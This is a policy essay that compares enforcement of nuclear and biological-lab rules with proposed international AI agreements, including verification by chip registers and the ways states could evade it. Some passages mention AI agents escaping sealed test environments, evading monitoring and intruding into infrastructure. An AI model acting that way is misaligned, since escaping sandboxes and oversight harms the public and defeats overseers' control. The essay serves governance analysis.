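The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it by running a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of the network was under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when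 a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the breach in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but nobody ever punished it.

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The Bush administration argued that inspections would not catch cheats, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and that they would expose trade secrets and work on biological defence. The first objection is serious, because a laboratory can destroy a culture in an hour and grow another from a single vial, so an inspector may find nothing even at a site that has made weapons. But the Soviet programme included huge production plants, and their purpose would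 have been much harder to hide if the treaty had provided for visits.

### Peach Bottom

A licensing authority has more leverage than a treaty body because operators cannot run a facility without its permission. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the people who operate them, stations inspectors at the plants, and can order a plant to shut down.

On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A worker had tipped it off anonymously, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). On 31 March the commission ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours; the other was already shut for refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that staff had slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months,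 particularly at night, and that managers either condoned it or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), by the commission's executive director, Stello, adds that operators had also played video games and left the controls unattended.

The NRC later proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine up to then, and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, the first fines it had proposed for individuals (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The plant also stood idle for two years, which cost the company about $250 million, or 200 times its fine, mostly for modifications and replacement electricity (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). A company that saw a one-in-five chance of each penalty would expect to lose $50 million from the closure and $250,000 from the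 fine.

Smaller penalties had not been enough. An NRC chronology lists two in the ten months before the shutdown, including a $200,000 fine after operators withdrew a control rod out of sequence. The shutdown led to new managers from shift level up to the chief executive, about half of them from outside the company, and to promotion by performance instead of seniority, according to notes on a commissioner's visit in March 1989 filed with Stello's paper. The company retrained every operator and replaced the high-backed chairs in the control room with less comfortable ones. The case is clearly at enforcement level 5, because the NRC made a detailed improvement plan a condition of restarting.

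The NRC was less strict two decades later, when it learned that security guards at the same plant were napping on duty. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists complains that the NRC neither fined the new owner nor closed a reactor. The group accepts that the 1980s case differed in that managers had known about the sleeping and tolerated it.

### Davis-Besse

The same regulator hesitated over the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the most serious safety problem at an American reactor since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In 2001, after inspectors found cracked tubes at another reactor, the NRC asked plants of a similar type to check theirs by the end of the year, which required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until its refuelling stop at the end of March 2002, and the two sides settled on mid-February.

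On 7 March, during repairs, workers discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracks for years and eaten through about six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, concludes that if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

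FirstEnergy had lied to get the delay. NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005) finds that the company knowingly gave false information about its earlier inspections and that the commission would have closed the plant at once if it had known about the leak. The Department of Justice alleged that two employees also supplied photographs with misleading captions.

But the NRC had its own evidence. Its inspectors knew about rust and boric acid deposits on the lid but did not recognise what they meant. It had rated the operator a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. It had even drafted a shutdown order. The GAO found that the risk estimate the NRC used to justify the delay was badly flawed and still exceeded the level the agency normally accepts. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had "strong justification" for an early shutdown but wanted to spare the owner the expense, according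 to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. The commissioners called the inspector general's report largely "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in a published reply (NRC, 2003). The GAO's account is damning whatever the officials' motive, because the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to close a plant and did not explain its decision in writing for over a year.

After the hole came to light, the NRC kept the plant shut for two years. NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004) approved the restart on 8 March 2004. In 2005 the commission proposed a fine of $5.45 million, explaining that the long closure had already cost the company a great deal. The law would have allowed about $75 million for just one of the violations. In January 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged three men and won convictions against two, who received probation and fines of $7,500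 and $4,500.

The case also changed the rules for other plants. NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists compulsory inspections of reactor lids, better training and regular checks on whether companies keep their promises to the commission. In 2010 one of these inspections found new cracks at Davis-Besse before they could do similar damage. That is unusually good evidence that enforcement after one near miss helped to prevent another. In 2004, however, the GAO thought the NRC had dealt with this type of corrosion but still had no reliable way to notice when a plant's safety was getting worse.

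### Texas A&M

American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the federal government. Staff need clearance before working with these agents, and the laboratory must report exposures and accept inspections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can suspend the work.

In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria in the laboratory, and the university did not report it for a year. CDC inspectors found poorly guarded pathogens and unauthorised staff over three years of visits. Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny* notes that they did not learn of the infection, although an employee was at home sick during their 2006 inspection. The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, uncovered the infection by requesting the university's records.

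The CDC inspected the laboratory in April 2007 and stopped its work on the bacterium two days later, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). On 30 June it suspended all research on select agents there. A CDC spokesman said in CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* that the agency had never issued such a broad order. The suspension was to last until the university had corrected the problems described in a 21-page report.

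The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that most earlier fines for breaking these rules ranged from about $12,000 to $50,000, and that Texas A&M first offered $10,000. In February 2008 it agreed to pay $1 million. In CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008), its new president, Elsa Murano, said she had proposed that sum to get the laboratory working again sooner. The threat of staying closed evidently influenced the university more than the prospect of a fine. The research made up 1% of the university's $570 million annual research spending, so the fine equalled about two months of spending on that research.

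It is harder to say how much changed at Texas A&M afterwards than at the two reactors. The university promised a model compliance programme, and inspectors were due back in March 2008 to check the corrections. It settled the case and denied liability. Edward Hammond, who had run the Sunshine Project, doubted that $1 million would deter other institutions and thought bad publicity mattered more. Enforcement continued, and HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a federal list of penalties, records a $110,000 settlement with a Missouri company in 2009 over unauthorised transfers.

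### Why closing a site worked

In all three American cases the authority acted before a disaster, because it did not need to prove that one was likely. The operator's licence required him to be awake, and the NRC could check whether he was without calculating how much a sleeping operator raises the chance of a meltdown. The company then had to show that it was fit to restart. By contrast, when OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it decided for itself when to resume, and Florida's request for a court order was still undecided weeks later.

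In each case the authority also had something physical to examine (a control room, a steel lid, a freezer full of pathogens) and a legal right to enter the building. Inspectors visited all three sites but missed the breaches until a worker, a repair crew or a campaign group revealed them. An AI inspectorate with offices inside every laboratory would probably miss breaches too. It would need protected whistleblowers and records that outsiders can request at least as much as inspectors.

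The power to withdraw a firm's permission to operate can deter even a firm that couldn't pay damages, because the firm would lose future income. But officials may hesitate to use such a severe sanction, and the NRC's inspector general thought this had happened at Davis-Besse. It would help to set clear rules in advance for when to close a site, which the NRC had not done.

Critics of licensing point out that a regulator with this much power can also block useful projects. The NRC authorised no construction of a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and slow growth in electricity demand explain much of that, but demanding and changing safety rules added to the costs. An AI licence that took years to obtain could do similar damage, particularly to small developers. The three cases described here are also weak evidence for such a licence. They all involved sites that already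 had permission, so they mainly support giving a regulator the power to stop an operator, rather than requiring approval before it starts.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Nuclear accounting works because a state that diverts ten kilograms of uranium has ten kilograms less in its stock. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a count would show nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Once someone has published the weights, guarding the original copy no longer prevents others from getting them.

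The select agent rules are a closer model for AI than nuclear safeguards, because germs multiply and AI models can be copied. Counting vials proves little, so the rules control who may enter the lab, what experiments they may do and what they must report. A similar licence for AI could require a developer to restrict access to its weights, seal its test environments and report every escape. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how the same problem can weaken agreements between states. If a government can hide, copy or destroy a banned item within an hour, other governments may decide that inspections are pointless and accept a promise instead.

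A second difference is that nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, and sometimes not until months after release. The IAEA can measure whether uranium is enriched to 3.67% or 60%, and everyone agrees that 60% is closer to what a bomb needs. Training compute is a much cruder measure of what a model can do, because better methods let later models do more with the same amount. A regulator therefore could not approve an AI model in advance the way it approves a reactor design.

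A regulator could still make a license depend on how a company works. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant broke rules about conduct, and an AI inspector could check comparable things, such as whether somebody is watching the agents, whether the monitoring covers all their actions, and whether they can reach the internet from a test that is supposed to be sealed. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses of this sort in 2026. An inspector could have looked for them without predicting how capable the next model would be, and METR and Redwood Research did find such flaws when OpenAI gave them access.

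Private companies lead the field in AI, which may be the hardest difference to overcome. The American government built the first reactors, so it had experts before there were any companies to license. AI developers employ most of the experts in their field and can pay far more than a regulator. Competition is another difference. When Peach Bottom closed, Philadelphia Electric bought electricity elsewhere and kept its customers, but an AI company that closed for two years would probably never catch up. The threat of closure would therefore be a strong deterrent, but officials might hesitate to carry it out for even longer than they did at Davis-Besse, especially if a foreign competitor stood to gain.

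Enforcing rules between states is even harder. The United States and China have the leading AI developers, and both can veto any action by the Security Council, so going through the Council, which has failed to change Iran's conduct, would not work against either. The OPCW avoided the veto when it suspended Syria by a vote of its members, but a similar vote would hardly make either country give up an advantage in AI.

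People who find the nuclear comparison useful reply that AI also depends on physical equipment. Frontier training needs many chips, housed in buildings that are difficult to hide. Reaching 10^26 operations in three months takes about 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Inspectors could count the chips and check the electricity supply, and a state could allow a large data centre to run only if it followed safe practices, as it does with a reactor.

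This is a good answer for training, and proposals for an international AI inspectorate rely on it heavily, but it has two weaknesses. A reactor's purpose is obvious from its design, but the same chips can train a frontier model, recommend videos or forecast the weather, so an inspector has to check what the chips are running as well as where they are. A finished model also needs far less hardware than its training did. A few servers in an ordinary office can run a copy long after the regulator has closed the data centre that trained it.

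## Proposed international agreements on advanced AI

No international agreement limits how powerful an AI model anyone may train. The one international treaty on AI is about human rights, and the other official efforts so far are a scientific panel, talks between the United States and China, and proposals from Canada and the EU. None has reached the first of the five enforcement levels. Researchers have designed much stricter agreements, but most depend on counting chips, which becomes a weaker check each year as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

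### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The negotiations took two years and also included the EU and 11 non-member states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights and that nobody uses them to undermine democratic institutions. The convention sets no limit on dangerous AI capabilities.

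Signing the convention does not bind a state until it ratifies. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the EU signed in September 2024 and the European Parliament later voted 455 to 101 in favour of joining, but the governments in the EU Council still had to give final approval. North Macedonia has also signed, and the Macedonian news site Meta.mk says the country must compare the text with its own laws before ratifying. The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump's hostility to global AI rules makes ratification unlikely.

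The convention does not cover national defence, and states may exempt activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply to a test in which an agent escapes and enters a government health portal, so it arguably covers more testing than the EU's AI Act.

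The convention places duties on states, which can choose how to deal with risks from private companies. States report to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine anyone. A government that ignored the convention would face little more than criticism from other parties.

### The UN panel and the US–China dialogue

The UN has set up a panel of 40 scientists and other experts who serve three-year terms. The panel prepared its first report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems and concluded that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A fuller report is due in 2027. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific rather than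 regulatory, so it cannot require developers to do anything.

The panel also reported that the United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. An agreement between the United States and China alone could therefore cover most frontier training.

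The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced further exchanges and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the US text uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

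A communication channel between the US and China could be valuable if an escaped AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, because the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who would be on each end of the line. The September texts specify neither.

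In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. US federal law does not require companies to report such incidents. California law does, but a state official thought the Hugging Face attack fell below its reporting threshold. The federal government might therefore learn of the next attack from a company's blog post.

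Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

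Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI, but gave two versions of it in one sentence. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone that chose its own target might break the first rule but comply with the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the understanding, so none settles which version he meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

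Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Canada's board and the EU's pact

Canada wants a permanent institution, and in September Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body (CityNews, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would check that models do what they are supposed to do before they are released (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). By 3 December, Solomon considered the body urgent but would not confirm that it would be created (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

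Carney's proposal is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis. The board cannot make law. Its members agree on standards, such as how much capital the largest banks need, and each country's regulator imposes them. This arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because the United States has no federal regulator for frontier models. An American developer could ignore an AI board's evaluation unless state law or the law of a large foreign market required it to comply.

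In September, Canada and 19 other countries called at the UN for states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey among the others. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

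The EU hopes that Trump's losses in the November elections will make a global pact easier to reach. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says that working with Congress creates an opening, though it will take time, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The EU is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The open letter from European policy organisations asks it to support Canada's board as well.

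The election probably helps less than the EU hopes. Congress can pass laws, but the president negotiates treaties, and the Senate cannot vote on one that Trump never signs. Approval also takes a two-thirds majority, so if all 100 senators vote, the 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans.

### Three designs

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered, monitored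 facility.

The 16-chip limit makes sense alongside the ban because 16 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A group that stayed just below the limit therefore could not do much harm on its own.

A technical body set up by the coalition would carry out the inspections. States that broke the rules or stayed outside could face economic sanctions and, as a last resort, force. States would join mostly out of fear. Each member would give up the race in return for assurance that its rivals had stopped too, and everyone would keep the safe AI applications that already exist. This depends on governments agreeing about how dangerous superintelligence would be. The threat of force is credible only against weaker states, since an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war.

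*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states agree on common standards for regulating civilian AI, with no cap on training. An International AI Organization would check whether each government enforces the standards, as the UN's aviation agency does for air safety, and would certify governments rather than companies. Members would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

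The incentive here is access to trade, which can appeal even to governments that don't believe in existential risk. But the sanction is weakest against the United States, where it matters most. If the United States refused certification, members would have to do without American AI, which many of their own businesses depend on.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes more centralised control than either. A single international laboratory would develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. Members would share the benefits, which gives them a reason to join. The proposal deliberately leaves open how governments would enforce the ban, so it has no detailed plan for inspections or sanctions.

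### How inspectors would check

Any agreement that limits training needs a way to detect training. The usual proposals combine four checks.

Under a proposed chip register, factories would record every advanced chip they make, and owners would report each sale, move or breakdown. This is feasible because few factories can make such chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the leading ones outside China. Inspectors would need the same access to factories in China as to those elsewhere, and governments would also have to find the chips already in use, including smuggled ones.

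Inspectors would visit declared data centres, compare chips' serial numbers with the register and look for missing chips. They would prefer electronic identity checks to stickers, which are easier to fake. Satellite images, electricity use and orders for transformers or cooling equipment could point to undeclared sites.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what a cluster is computing. The cluster's chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model weights they are processing, and the developer would keep a full record of the training run. An inspector would then repeat short, randomly chosen parts of the run and check whether the results match the fingerprints. A mismatch would show that the developer had described the run falsely. Inspectors could do this in a secure room on the developer's premises, so the weights would never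 leave.

Cruder signs of a large training run include power use and the traffic between chips, because such runs normally keep thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because a model trained that way spends much of its time producing answers.

A large training run involves many engineers, and one of them may be willing to report a violation. A treaty could require states to let inspectors interview staff in private, and could offer whistleblowers rewards and a safe place to live. These measures do not depend on hardware, so they would still be useful if someone found a way to falsify the chips' records.

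RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and checks that rely on people. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. According to the paper, many of these technologies have yet to be built or properly tested, so an agreement signed now would have to rely mainly on counting chips, visiting sites and talking to people.

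### A worked example

Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to approve every training run of 10^26 operations or more. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed completes 4 × 10^14 per second. The run therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the developer needs about 29,000 chips. A site with that many chips draws roughly 40 megawatts, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing.

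Now suppose that better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a third of the computation each year. The developer needs fewer than 10,000 chips after one year, and the numbers keep falling:

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,070 |
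| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |

If the threshold stays at 10^26, a developer could train the same model a year later without reporting it. To keep covering that model, the treaty would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. After four years, inspectors would be looking for 360 chips, which draw about half a megawatt and fit in an ordinary building. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

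More efficient training would also weaken a ban on training runs above a fixed size. At this rate of progress, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as today's 10^26 run in a little over four years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can work anywhere and test their ideas on small machines.

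The threefold rate is plausible but uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Its range was 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past gain appeared only at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If that pattern continues, a strict cap would remain effective for longer than the table suggests, because everyone under it would be training smaller models.

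### Secret and scattered training

A government could hide a training run on a military base or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. At first this would be difficult, because it would have to obtain 29,000 unregistered chips and keep many people quiet while it built the site. Even if inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding the site each month, independent of earlier months, they would have a 98% chance of finding one that takes 18 months to build and use. But a site that needs only 360 chips might be ready in weeks and give inspectors almost nothing to notice.

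Smuggled chips strengthen this objection. The best-known middle estimate is that 140,000 reached China in 2024, enough for almost five simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. Those chips presumably went to many buyers, but a government could collect them before a treaty took effect. A register would need an amnesty or a reward for owners who declare chips they should not have.

Developers can also spread training over many places. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method that let eight groups of chips train one model while exchanging data 500 times less often than in standard training. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model across three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it did not show that the method works for a frontier model.

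A developer could divide 29,000 chips among 100 sites, each drawing about 0.4 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss them. These chips would still have to be registered, because registration applies wherever chips are located. A developer would need more than 1,800 separate sites to avoid registration under the 16-chip limit, and someone at any of them could reveal the scheme. However, the limit would also affect universities and ordinary businesses, since 16 H100s cost only about half a million dollars.

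### Refusal by the great powers

Political opposition is a more serious obstacle than any of these technical problems. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow (VOA). China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep developing AI.

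Supporters of a treaty reply that governments can change their minds quickly when frightened. Trump went from rejecting global control to announcing joint guardrails in two months, after the summer's intrusions. Some American politicians want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Rivals have also accepted inspections before. The Soviet Union began letting American inspectors into its missile sites in 1988.

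Other countries have some leverage too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of the factories that produce those chips are in Taiwan. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply anyone outside an agreement, but Taiwan is very unlikely to cut off the United States, which it relies on for its defence.

The reply shows that refusal may not last, but gives no date. Meanwhile, the incident channel is the best place to start, because neither country has to slow down to use it and a shared definition of a serious incident would be useful in any later treaty.

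### Power in the hands of inspectors

Inspectors who could enter every data centre would learn valuable trade and military secrets. A government might place spies among them, or use the inspectorate to hold back competitors. A single world laboratory would be even more dangerous, because whoever controlled it would have no rival. RAND's paper also warns that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

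Careful design can reduce the risk. One team could count chips while another checks computations, with neither seeing the other's data. Equipment inside the data centre could report only whether a run stayed below the limit. Each side could appoint inspectors and examine the monitoring devices before installation. The treaty could also expire unless its members renewed it. The milder standards proposal largely avoids the risk because its organisation audits governments and does not need to see any models.

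Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a related worry in September when he objected to Amodei's request for looser competition rules that would let companies coordinate on safety. He feared that a few Silicon Valley companies would set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reported. A treaty could have the same effect if it let existing frontier developers keep their models but stopped anyone else from catching up. The ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would do this unless it also restricted the models that the leading companies have already trained.
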